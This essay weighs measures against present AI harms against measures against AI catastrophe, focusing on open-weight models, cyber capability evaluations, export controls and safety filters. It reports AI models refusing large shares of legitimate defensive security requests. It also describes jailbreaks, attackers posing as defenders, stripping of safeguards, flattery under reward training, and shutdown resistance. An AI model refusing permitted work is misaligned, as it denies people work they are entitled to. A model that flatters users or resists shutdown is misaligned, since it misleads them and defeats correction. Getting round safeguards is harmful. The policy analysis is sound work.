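# Conflicts between reducing present AI harms and preventing AI catastrophe

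## Two kinds of AI harm, and when measures against them conflict

Artificial intelligence (AI) already harms some people, and many researchers fear that it could one day do harm on a vastly larger scale. Governments and AI companies have adopted measures against both dangers, and many of those measures help with both. But some measures that protect people from today's systems can make a later disaster more likely, and some precautions against disaster can leave people worse off now.

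Near-term harm is harm that AI systems already cause or are about to cause. *The False Choice in the Debate Over Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Tokson, Arbel and Lin, 2024) describes how a model that learns from past hiring decisions that favoured men marks women down, as Amazon's hiring algorithm did. Criminals also use AI to commit fraud, imitating a real person's face or voice to trick a victim into handing over money.

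Catastrophe means harm on the scale of mass death, the collapse of critical infrastructure or a lasting loss of human control over AI. It could result from misuse, such as a small group using AI to design a biological or chemical weapon. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) cites a demonstration that a system built to design medicines could just as easily generate thousands of potential chemical warfare agents. Catastrophe could also result from an AI system's own behavior. A system with a badly specified goal might resist shutdown because it could not reach that goal once it stopped running.

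According to the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), AI has already done real damage through crime, false information and failures of critical systems, but the conditions that could trigger a catastrophe are still poorly understood.

Cyberattacks also blur the line between the two. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) had 272 experts judge 24 AI risks on a single five-step scale of severity. The top step, "catastrophic", covered outcomes such as more than a million deaths or more than 100 billion US dollars in losses. For weapons and cyberattacks, the experts gave that step an average probability of 21% for 2025 to 2030, assuming no new precautions. These estimates are judgments that can't be checked against a count of past catastrophes, but they do spread one kind of event across the whole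 scale. An attack that locks a clinic's files for ransom and an attack that shuts down a national power grid can start from the same skill of finding flaws in software and writing code to exploit them. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that criminals and state-linked attackers already use AI for such work, and that in one competition an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software.

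The two kinds of harm are also hard to separate because, as *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) describes, ordinary present-day systems could worsen already identified dangers to humanity's survival, even without superhuman AI. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, go further and argue that work on bias or privacy belongs to the same field as work on catastrophe, because both try to reduce harm from AI. The split between near-term harm and catastrophe also differs from the one that *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) draws between harm from incompetent systems and harm from competent systems with the wrong aim. The distinction is still useful, because finding a conflict only requires identifying which risk a measure lowers and which it raises.

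### How developers build and restrain a model

An AI model is a program that learned from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. What it learned is stored in its weights, a very large set of numbers that determine how strongly the parts of its network affect one another. Training repeatedly adjusts these numbers so that the model makes fewer mistakes. A developer can keep the weights on its own servers and sell access to the model, or it can publish them. Models with published weights are called open-weight models, and anyone can download, run and alter them.

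The usual way to alter a finished model is fine-tuning, which means training it further on a smaller body of material, such as medical scans, to change what it does well. In reinforcement learning, the model produces an answer, a person or program scores it, and training shifts the weights towards answers that score well. The score only approximates what the developer wants. Bengio and colleagues note that models rewarded for human approval sometimes flatter users when they should correct them.

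Developers use these techniques for refusal training, which teaches a model to decline certain requests, such as those for bomb-making instructions. This training changes the model's weights, so its effects are present in every copy of the model. However, further fine-tuning can undo them, and users can sometimes get around them by rewording a request or splitting it into harmless-looking steps. A safety filter is a separate program that checks requests or answers and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. Because the filter is not part of the weights, anyone running a downloaded copy of the model can leave it out.

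Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text, called the chain of thought, helps the model with hard problems, and others can inspect it. A monitor is a person or program that checks the reasoning or the model's actions for signs of misbehaviour. In red-teaming, testers try to make a system do what it should not, so that the developer finds weaknesses before attackers exploit them.

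### The test for a conflict

The terms for the side effects of safety measures come from older research on health and environmental regulation. In *Managing the Iatrogenic Risks of Risk Management* ("iatrogenic" describes harm caused by medical care), Wiener (1998) distinguishes the target risk, which a measure aims to reduce, from the countervailing risk, which it increases. His clearest example is car airbags. By 1997, US regulators credited passenger-side airbags with saving 164 lives and blamed them for killing 32 children.

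Wiener represents the choice as a curve on a graph, with protection against the target risk on one axis and protection against the countervailing risk on the other. The curve marks the best combinations that current means allow. Weakening airbags moves a country along the curve, so that fewer children die but more adults do. An airbag that adjusts to the person in the seat moves the whole curve outward, making both groups safer. Wiener calls such a change "risk-superior". It avoids the decision, required when moving along the curve, about how much each group's safety should count.

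A measure creates a conflict between reducing near-term harm and preventing catastrophe if it lowers the risk of one, raises the risk of the other, and has no available version that avoids the increase. The increase counts only if it goes beyond what people can already do without the measure. AI researchers call this added risk marginal risk. For example, if an attacker can find instructions in a library, an AI model that repeats them adds little.

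"Available" is the hardest word in the test to apply. In Wiener (2020), *Learning to Manage the Multirisk World*, the solution to the airbag problem combines smarter airbags with a requirement that children ride in the back. Smarter airbags took engineering, but a regulator could have thought of the seating rule at the start. So an apparent conflict may only mean that nobody has looked hard enough for a better version of a measure, and a real one may disappear when the technology improves.

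Publishing the weights of a highly capable model passes the test, at least for now. Outside researchers can examine such a model for discrimination and other faults without the developer's permission, which helps against near-term harm. But Bengio and colleagues point out that a developer cannot recall weights after release, and that users can more easily remove the safeguards and can run the model where nobody monitors them. If the model can give real help with a weapon, publication raises the risk of catastrophe. The developer could instead offer the model only through its own servers, but then outsiders would again depend on the developer for access. It could also filter dangerous material out of the training data, which Bengio and colleagues consider promising, or train the model to resist harmful fine-tuning, which researchers have found difficult to do robustly. If those methods mature,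 publishing the weights could stop passing the test.

Red-teaming fails it. Tokson and colleagues observe that the same exercise can check whether a model produces toxic text and can reveal how easily people manipulate it, how it behaves in unfamiliar situations and how much dangerous information it holds. The first finding bears on near-term harm and the others bear on catastrophe as well. Both risks fall, so there is no countervailing risk to avoid. (Publishing what the testers found is a separate measure, and it needs a test of its own.)

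The test is hard to apply because the two kinds of AI harm leave different evidence. Near-term harms more often have victims who can be counted, much as regulators could count the children killed by airbags and revise the rule. Wiener warns that this sort of learning fails for the most extreme risks, which are too rare to provide experience and too destructive to wait for. Anyone who claims that a measure makes catastrophe more likely therefore has to argue from laboratory results, smaller incidents or reasoning about how the measure works.

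### Rivalry for attention

A more familiar complaint is that talk of catastrophe distracts people from the harm AI does now. In 2023 the editors of the journal *Nature* urged readers to "[s]top talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", a line that *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes. The same complaint appeared in September 2026 in the headline of Ball's (2026) *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*. That November, Ethan Mollick of the Wharton business school complained that doomsday hype was "stealing all the attention", as Mills (2026) reported in *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats*.

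Even if the complaint is right, it describes a rivalry, which does not meet the test for a conflict. Two causes that compete for the same journalists or budget can both gain if the budget grows. In a conflict, a measure raises one risk through the same mechanism that lowers the other, and more money does not change that.

Swoboda and colleagues set the complaint out as a formal argument. The first premise is that talk of existential risk, by which they mean the risk of human extinction, has four effects: it feeds hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they push for self-regulation, lets companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws for systems that do not exist yet. The second premise is that anything with these effects distracts from present harms. For each effect, they ask whether it exists, whether talk of extinction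 caused it, and whether it would distract anyone.

Most of the links are weak. Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold from 2022, to 25.2 billion dollars, but the success of ChatGPT explains that growth better than fear of extinction does. Tobacco and energy executives have also dominated policy debates, typically by playing risks down. In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed the bill aimed at catastrophic risk. Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the distraction claim is "largely unsupported".

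That verdict seems fair given the evidence critics had offered, but it does not refute their claim. A handful of mostly American examples cannot show what lawmakers would have done if nobody had mentioned extinction. Risto Uuk, one of the paper's authors, also works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development. Uuk and his co-authors concede that some trade-offs are possible. For example, somebody worried about discrimination might put cleaner training data first, while somebody worried about extinction might think that effort ineffective. This is rivalry again, because cleaning bias out of the data takes time and money, but nothing in the example suggests that it makes extinction more likely.

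*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, PNAS, 2025) tested the claim on members of the public in three preregistered online experiments between February and June 2024. There were 10,800 participants, most of them in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. One group read five news headlines, with opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups read about immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated what AI could cause, how likely it was and how much it would matter.

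The doomsday headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause existential harm by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, in both studies that used that scale. They did not reduce concern about immediate harms, which rose slightly in the first study. In the third study, the only one with charted ratings, people considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones whichever headlines they had read.

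In the second study, however, the doomsday headlines lowered the rated impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. After correction for the number of hypotheses, this result narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (adjusted p = 0.051). The third study, which was larger, found no such drop. The drop was most likely noise, but it is why Hoes and Gilardi call their evidence on this outcome mixed.

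Reading five headlines once in an online survey is also very different from seeing years of news coverage, and the survey measured opinions rather than government spending. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the field, counts the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open the effect on funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Nobody has run a comparable experiment on institutions, and it is hard to see how anyone could. The review also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas make documented harms less visible.

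### The case that the two aims support each other

Tokson and colleagues, three law professors, think the choice between reducing present harms and preventing catastrophe is a false one. They argue that serious harm of either kind calls for oversight at every stage of a model's life, from design to the changes people make after release. If a law meant to address discrimination required the government to screen models, officials would also have a chance to catch a dangerous system, and lawmakers could later amend that law more easily than write a new one. Liability for accidents would lead developers to test carefully in general. Fear of catastrophe would also bring money and political momentum to efforts against present harms, including from people who are not moved by concerns about privacy and discrimination.

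Some later evidence contradicts the claim about momentum. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports a test of campaign messages on 1,063 respondents. Messages about existential risk mobilised people least, in every demographic group, and messages about risks to jobs and to children mobilised them most. Fear of catastrophe might still sway legislators or donors, whom the test did not cover, but it looks like a poor way to rouse public support for AI regulation.

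The rest of the argument holds up well for the measures it names, and it is a good reason to doubt any conflict that is merely asserted. But it generalizes from the two aims to every measure people might take in pursuing them. Tokson and colleagues write that there is "little reason to think" that addressing one category of risk will impede addressing others, yet they do not check individual measures for exceptions. Two aims can agree on nearly everything and still conflict over a particular rule. One of the paper's own examples could be such a case. Tokson and colleagues suggest that laws against immediate harms might deter open-source AI development, and they count this as a gain for both aims because it would reduce wrongful practices now and risky development later. They do not consider what people lose when they can no longer download a model and examine it themselves.

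## Open weights: outside scrutiny and the spread of dangerous capability

People can download a model and examine it themselves only if the developer publishes the weights. Many people call such models "open source", but *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that developers often release less than the label implies. Many keep the training data and much of the code private, so outsiders can run and alter the model but could not rebuild it from scratch. The weights are usually enough to study a model or misuse it.

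### What publication changes

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models, describes the practical benefits of open weights in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. No data goes back to the provider, which matters to anyone handling medical or legal records. The provider can't change or withdraw a model that somebody has built a service on. Users pay only for computing.

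A company that runs its own model can screen and log requests, ban abusers, repair a failed safeguard and, if necessary, switch the model off. AISI notes that a developer permanently loses these options when it publishes the weights. Licence terms don't replace them. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Meta's open models were used for Chinese military purposes although the licence forbade it.

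Users can also weaken safeguards by accident. Özcan and colleagues describe research in which well-meaning users weakened a model's safety training while adapting it, and standard tests often missed the damage. A business could do this to its own customer-service model without finding out.

Released weights cannot be recalled, which is also a reason to delay release while the evidence is limited. A developer that discovers a dangerous ability a week after release can publish a safer version, but the first one stays in circulation.

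### What outsiders learn from the weights

Researchers can measure a closed model's bias by sending it requests and comparing the answers, but finding the cause or repairing it usually takes more access. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) had models screen job applications. When they added realistic details, such as a company description and an instruction to accept only the best candidates, interview rates for different races and genders diverged by up to 12%. The gaps favoured Black over white applicants and women over men, and they appeared in both commercial closed models and open ones. Telling the models not to discriminate did not reliably help. Karvonen and Marks then identified the patterns in a model's internal calculations that tracked race and gender, and neutralised them while the model ran. This brought the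 gap below 2.5% in every case, but they could do it only with models whose weights they had.

An older experiment shows why internal access matters for explanation too. In *Investigating Gender Bias in Language Models Using Causal Mediation Analysis* (2020), Vig and colleagues gave GPT-2, an early OpenAI model with public weights, openings such as "The nurse said that" and recorded whether it predicted "she" or "he" next. They then changed one internal component at a time to the value it would have had if the sentence had named a man, and measured how much the prediction changed. A small share of the components accounted for much of the effect. Someone who can only type questions and read the replies could not run this experiment.

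Weights also help researchers find out what a model has memorised. *Extracting Memorized Pieces of (Copyrighted) Books from Open-Weight Language Models* (Cooper et al., 2025) calculated how likely a model was to reproduce a given passage word for word. The calculation needs the exact probability the model assigns to each successive piece of text, which closed services mostly withhold. Most models had memorised little of most books, but Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised a few almost entirely, including the first Harry Potter novel. The study was about copyright, but the same method could check whether a model has memorised somebody's address or medical history.

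Outside scrutiny may not require public weights. Casper and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors need to see inside a model, but they also describe ways to arrange this without publishing the weights, such as letting auditors work on the developer's premises or through a secured connection. This is the most promising way to allow scrutiny without spreading dangerous capability. Its weakness is that the developer chooses who gets access and may exclude researchers whose questions are unwelcome.

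None of these three studies needed the weights of the most capable model of its day, so restricting only the most powerful models would still allow a good deal of research. That research would do less for people screened for a job or a loan by a powerful closed model, because a finding about Llama may not hold for another company's model.

### The harm open weights already do

Open image models have made sexual abuse material much easier to produce. In 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds such material and has it taken down, counted 20,254 AI-generated images posted to a single dark-web forum in one month. Its analysts examined the 11,108 that looked most likely to be criminal and judged that 2,978 broke UK law on child sexual abuse imagery. Offenders favoured openly available models, which they could run offline where no company would notice. In 2025 the charity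 found 3,440 AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse, up from 13 the year before. The video count covers every kind of generator, so it doesn't show how many videos were made with open-weight models.

Adults are targets as well. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) searched public model-sharing sites for image models tuned to produce likenesses of an identifiable person. They found almost 35,000, which users had downloaded nearly 15 million times since late 2022. In 96% of cases the person was a woman. Some were celebrities, and others had only a small following on social media.

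These figures show openness harming people today, although it is usually thought to protect people now and endanger them later. The models responsible are image generators, which nobody expects to help build a weapon. Restricting them would create little or no conflict between the two aims, though artists and researchers would still lose something. The conflict arises with models that write text and code, because releasing them openly improves scrutiny and privacy but also spreads a skill that could do far more damage.

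### How far open models trail closed ones

Evaluators have measured hacking better than any other dangerous skill. AISI gave models 70 short tasks, ranging from problems that a technically minded beginner could solve to problems for people with a decade of experience. It also had models try to break into simulated networks on their own. One of these networks, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines and a chain of 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

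The best open model at the time was GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai released in June 2026. On the short tasks, it performed about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On the simulated networks, it got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. In July 2026, AISI therefore put the lag at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. The network result is weaker because AISI had few networks to test on and none had human defenders.

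The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, independently reached a similar figure. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model matched Opus 4.6 in cyber skills and GPT-5.2, a closed model from December 2025, in overall ability. The lag was about four months in cyber skills and six months overall.

A lag measured in months can understate the difference in ability between open and closed models. In April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the biggest jumps AISI had recorded. CAISI compared GLM-5.2 with both on ExploitBench, which gives a model 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code and scores how powerful an attack it builds from each. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% of the available points, compared with 40.7% for GPT-5.5 and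 57.2% for Mythos Preview. AISI cautioned that it could not predict from its figures whether open models would repeat the April jump.

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026 and published its weights later that month. By at least one measure, the model came close to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release less than five months earlier. In September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, reported Anthropic's tests of the model. GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts, and Mythos Preview did so in 56, according to the count in Blanco (2026), *GLM-5.3*. Other tests put GLM-5.3 further behind. The table combines figures that Z.ai published at the launch, as the reporters Baptista and Chen relayed them, with results from Anthropic and the security firm Irregular in AsiaOne's *Chinese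 AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

| What the test measures | GLM-5.3 | Closed model | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and confirming flaws in code (CyberGym) | 84.5% | 83.8% (Mythos 5) | Baptista and Chen |
| Turning known flaws into attacks (ExploitBench) | 54.4% | 78.0% (Mythos 5) | Baptista and Chen |
| Attack-building tasks finished in six hours | 130 | 247 (Mythos 5) | Baptista and Chen |
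| Share of attempts that gave a working attack | 12% | 14% (Mythos Preview) | AsiaOne |
| Multi-stage attacks completed at least once | 3 of 13 | 9 of 10 (GPT-6 Astra, on a different set) | AsiaOne |

GLM-5.3 finds flaws as well as the closed models do, but it falls behind in building strong attacks and sustaining long operations. CAISI again estimated a lag of about four months. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good at developing attack code as its predecessor, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

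The safeguards that came with these models were weak even before anyone removed them. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most requests that stated a malicious purpose, but none of ten tasks that asked it to develop an attack without saying why. It also answered sensitive questions about biology far more often than US models did, though CAISI scored only whether it answered and in how much detail, not whether the answers were correct. In Anthropic's simulations, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic sells closed models and gains when customers distrust open ones, so its report warrants the same caution as any competitor's review. However, Irregular's results agree with Anthropic's on this point, since GLM-5.3 refused none of the offensive tasks the firm set.

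### The marginal-risk test

A lag tells defenders how long they have before a skill spreads. It doesn't tell them how much extra harm will follow. For that, the most widely used method comes from Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They thought that many warnings about open models described what a model could do without asking what a criminal could already do without it. Their test has six steps:

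1. Name the threat precisely, including who would attack whom and how. "Cyberattacks" is too vague. "Criminal gangs using a model to find unknown flaws in hospital software" would do.
2. Estimate how much of this harm happens already, without open models.
3. List the defences that already exist against it, such as software updates or criminal law.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the harm, compared with search engines, existing tools and closed models.
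5. Ask how easily defenders could adapt to whatever has been added.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties, so that others can see what would change the answer.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the test to earlier studies of seven kinds of misuse and found that most had skipped steps. They also worked through two cases themselves. They judged that open models added little risk in the automated discovery of software flaws, since capable tools already existed and defenders could use the new models too. They reached the opposite conclusion about sexual images made without the subject's consent, because open models had made these much easier to produce and the defences were poor.

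The download figures show that the verdict on images has held up, but the one on hacking looks out of date because the evidence at the fourth step has changed. In early 2024 no open model could find a flaw in a serious piece of software and build a complete attack on it without help, but GLM-5.3 can. It is also cheap. AISI estimated that a full-length attempt on one of its simulated networks cost about $46 with the earlier GLM-5.2, compared with $85 with the older Claude models.

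The same skill has helped defenders, which bears on the fifth step. Axios reported in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* that Z.ai says its GLM models found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them serious or critical. Fasano and colleagues write that trusted organisations using Mythos Preview found more than 10,000, and they accept that GLM-5.3 can help defenders too. But finding a flaw protects people only once someone has fixed it and they have installed the fix, and attackers can still exploit any machine that hasn't been updated.

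Evidence of actual damage is scarce. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter *Interconnects*, noted on 6 October that more than a month after the release nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3. Blanco reports that Lambert took this as a weakness in the case for a ban. It is some evidence against the most alarming forecasts, but not strong evidence, because a month is short, victims often stay silent and investigators can't easily tell which model an attacker ran on their own computers. According to Axios, researchers at the company Dream reported a related incident shortly before Z.ai's August announcement, in which attackers used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. The marginal risk for hacking is probably no longer low, but nobody yet knows how high it is.

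The test is also flawed in its choice of baseline. Before OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models in 2025, its researchers trained a version to be as dangerous as they could make it, and concluded that it would add only marginally to the biological capabilities of existing open models. That is a sensible check on one release. But if every developer compares its model with the last open one, each can truthfully report a small addition while the total grows without limit. A fixed baseline, such as what people could do with no open model at all, would avoid this. Developers presumably prefer a baseline that moves with each release because a fixed one would make them answer for risks that earlier developers created.

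### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Removing a model's refusals exposes dangerous material only if the model has learned it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this idea in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by training language models of 6.9 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights) from scratch on data filtered to remove texts about dangerous biology. They then tried to teach the models the missing material with up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens, or word fragments, of text related to biological threats. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models with safeguards added after training, and they did no worse at unrelated tasks.

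An important weakness of the filtered models was that they could still use dangerous information given to them, for instance through a search tool. Filtering keeps a fact out of a model's memory but doesn't make the model worse at reasoning about it. An experiment on small models also doesn't settle what would happen with a model a hundred times larger, which might work out some of the missing information for itself.

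Filtering training data would probably do less against hacking than against bioweapons, because hacking draws on a general skill rather than a body of facts such as a recipe for a pathogen. A model that can repair a program can often find ways to break it, and no developer will remove programming from the training data. Developers can at least avoid adding to the problem by not training models specifically to find vulnerabilities. Axios reported that Z.ai gave GLM-5.3 such training by having it practise in controlled environments.

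Other researchers are trying to build models whose safeguards survive tampering. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an October article in *MIT Technology Review*, mentions a recent preprint that found that no current approach withstands every attack.

### Releasing later, or by degrees

Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while it tested the model and gave selected security partners access. A governance researcher at Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, believed Z.ai was the first Chinese lab to publicly cite safety as a reason for delaying open weights, according to *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026).

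The two-week delay set a useful precedent but achieved little. Z.ai described three protections: systems to screen risky requests, monitoring of the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. Anyone with a downloaded copy can leave out the first two, and Anthropic found the third easy to get past. Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control what people did with the model after release. The delay was also too short for outsiders to report their findings before release. CAISI published its assessment on 17 September and Anthropic on 29 September, weeks after the weights became public.

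A longer delay would do more, because defenders could use the new skill to find and fix flaws before everyone has it. AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as this kind of preparation time. Four months is enough to repair a web browser that updates itself, but probably not hospital equipment or industrial machinery, which operators may run for years without an update.

Özcan and colleagues propose basing release on risk. Developers and outside evaluators would assess each model, and models with more dangerous abilities would need stronger evidence of safety before being opened further. Most models would be unaffected. Among the ten most downloaded open text models in July 2025, some were about 400 times larger than others, so a single rule for "open-weight AI" makes little sense. *Media Monitor* notes that many experts favour a related scheme, in which a model starts closed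 and opens gradually as confidence in its safety grows.

This is the best available compromise, but it has two gaps. Somebody must decide when a model is too dangerous, and results vary between tests. GLM-5.3 looks nearly level with Mythos Preview on one test and far behind GPT-6 Astra on another. The scheme also works only if all capable developers follow it. Özcan and colleagues observe that one company can release, after minimal evaluation, a model that another considers too dangerous to publish. Developers that sign the European Union's voluntary code for general-purpose AI agree to build safeguards before release, because they can't monitor open models afterwards, but companies that decline to sign have made no such commitment.

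### Export controls

Although a government can forbid a company to export a product, it cannot recall model weights that people in many countries have copied. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that controls can still work if governments apply them at the right chokepoints.

The US government tried an export control on AI models in June 2026, and it failed. The Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign national access to two closed models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The government lifted the controls nearly three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to further safeguards. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (Cody, 2026) argues that the restriction was hard to sustain while people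 could get comparable capabilities elsewhere. It was also the wrong restriction for limiting open weights, because it applied to closed models, whose users a company can monitor, and not to open-weight models, whose users nobody can monitor.

Computer chips are a more natural chokepoint, because a company can't train a powerful model without enough advanced chips, whatever it plans to do with the weights. But chip controls that slow Chinese developers may also push them to publish their weights, which is the kind of release that supporters of the controls worry about most. Webster (2026) notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Chinese start-ups struggle to serve users and train their next models with the chips they have. Publishing the weights lets other people supply the computing power.

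### Whether to restrict open weights

The case for restriction is strongest where a mistake would be enormous and permanent. A society can patch its software and recover from a wave of hacking. A model that gave real help with a pathogen would be harder to recover from, because people can't be protected as quickly as software can be patched, and the weights would stay in circulation after the first attack. No such open model is known to exist. But open models' lag behind closed ones in hacking suggests that an open version could follow within months of a closed one, and no binding international rule would stop its release. On this view, governments should settle the rule before such a model is released. MacCarthy (2026), in *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, would require safety tests of all models, wherever they come from. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating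 AI Model Weights*, would include free speech protections in any US licensing of weights, though it is unclear whether weights count as speech.

More than a hundred companies, including Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and OpenAI, signed an open letter supporting open weights in 2026. Opponents of a ban argue that bad actors will obtain capable models regardless, so a ban would mainly deprive defenders of them. For example, Hugging Face, which hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to investigate a breach after closed models declined to help. Some also fear that a ban would concentrate power in a few firms. *When Guardrails Go Wrong* adds that openness makes technology safer by exposing it to scrutiny, and accuses closed companies of lobbying against cheaper rivals. Supporters of open weights can have commercial interests too, since Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on.

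Lambert's objection, as summarised in 4o4-ai's *Claude Mythos and misguided open weight fearmongering*, is more technical: critics assume that anyone who downloads the weights gets the full power of the model, when running it well takes computing power and surrounding software that most people lack. Webster agrees that the most capable open models can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to run at full capacity. That rules out a lone attacker with a laptop, but not one who rents the hardware by the hour, as AISI's 46-dollar estimate shows, or a state-backed group that owns it. Companies that rent out computing power could watch for abuse even when the model's developer cannot, though this remedy gets little attention.

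Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* predicts that criminals will use open weights for hacking and perhaps for small biological attacks, but it argues against pushing for restrictions now. Democracies, it says, hate spending money to prevent a disaster but respond forcefully after a minor one. AI should make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, so there will be a warning, and the public will then demand the restrictions it refuses today. The essay concludes that people worried about catastrophe should save their influence for the danger that gives no warning, a superintelligent system that hides its intentions until it can win.

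The essay concedes that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI progress so fast, that the small attack might never come before the large one. A second difficulty is that a ban after the first disaster would stop the next model but leave the one that caused the disaster on thousands of hard drives. Waiting for a warning works for hazards that a government can withdraw, such as a drug or an aircraft. For open weights, it works only if the model behind the first disaster is too weak to do the greater harm, however skilfully people later adapt it. That may well be true of GLM-5.3, but nobody can promise that it will be true of whichever model first frightens the public.

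In practice, China largely decides whether the strongest open models are released, because its companies publish them. An American ban on releasing weights would mostly affect weaker models, and GLM-5.3 would remain available. Beijing could stop its companies from publishing, as Webster observes, but it allowed the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. China benefits considerably from open models, which win goodwill and customers abroad, help its start-ups attract talent and investment, and undercut the high prices of American rivals. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) compares the strategy to Huawei's in telecommunications, with Chinese AI companies giving away the weights and selling related products and services.

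President Xi Jinping called for encouraging "open source and openness" in a speech in Shanghai in July 2026, and many observers took this as an endorsement of open models. Webster reads the speech as undecided, because it also asked for greater awareness of risk and for measures against loss of control. Chinese policy has long insisted on both development and security without saying which takes priority. Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would trigger a clampdown, since the state already watches the domestic internet closely. A cyber threat to China's own interests seems more likely to cause one. When Webster wrote in August, US and British testers had rated recent Chinese models significantly behind the best closed models at hacking. GLM-5.3's weights came out later that month, and Chinese hospitals and power companies are as exposed to attacks that use them as those in any other country.

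## Safety filters that block defenders as well as attackers

A hospital or power company under attack could use help from the most capable AI models, but most of those are closed, meaning their developers keep the weights private. This lets developers put a safety filter between the model and the public that an attacker can't simply delete. Such filters lower the risk that somebody uses a leading model to shut down a power grid or build a weapon. But the people who prevent or repair such damage ask many of the same questions as the people who cause it. A filter that blocks those questions keeps defenders from getting help they need, sometimes during an emergency.

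### Content without purpose

A filter checks text, so it may detect a working attack on a web server, but it cannot determine who wrote the attack or why somebody is asking about it. After a break-in, the victim's best evidence is often the log, a file that records what the intruder did on the computers. An investigator who asks a model to explain that log is submitting a long list of real attack commands. An attacker might submit exactly the same text to find out why the last attempt failed.

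Refusal training can also block defenders. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,390 legitimate requests from a US competition in which student teams defend working computer systems against professional attackers. Three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of the requests overall, counting evasive answers as refusals. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, OpenAI's GPT-4o refused 10.2% and Meta's open-weight Llama 3.3 refused 6.6%.

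The models refused most often on the most important defensive tasks. They turned down 43.8% of requests about hardening a system, which means closing its weak points before an attacker finds them, and 34.3% of requests to analyse malicious software. They refused 30.5% of requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of the rest. Campbell and colleagues could predict refusals fairly well from a numerical summary of a request's whole meaning, but hardly better than chance from listed keywords and claims of authorisation, so the words alone were not the cause. The models had apparently learned to refuse anything that resembled a harmful request, including a lot of defensive work.

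Students' requests were refused 21.8% of the time when they included a statement such as "I'm on the blue team" (the defending side), compared with 11.6% when they didn't. When Campbell and colleagues removed these statements from the refused requests and tried again, the refusal rate on the same tasks fell to 13.7%. Some of that drop may be luck, since a model can refuse a request once and comply the next time. But there is good reason not to rely on such statements, because attackers can make them too. In *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent shows cost*, the Reuters reporters Soni and Singh write that attackers in recent breaches tricked models by presenting the work as defensive. Defenders therefore need some way to show who they are outside the conversation.

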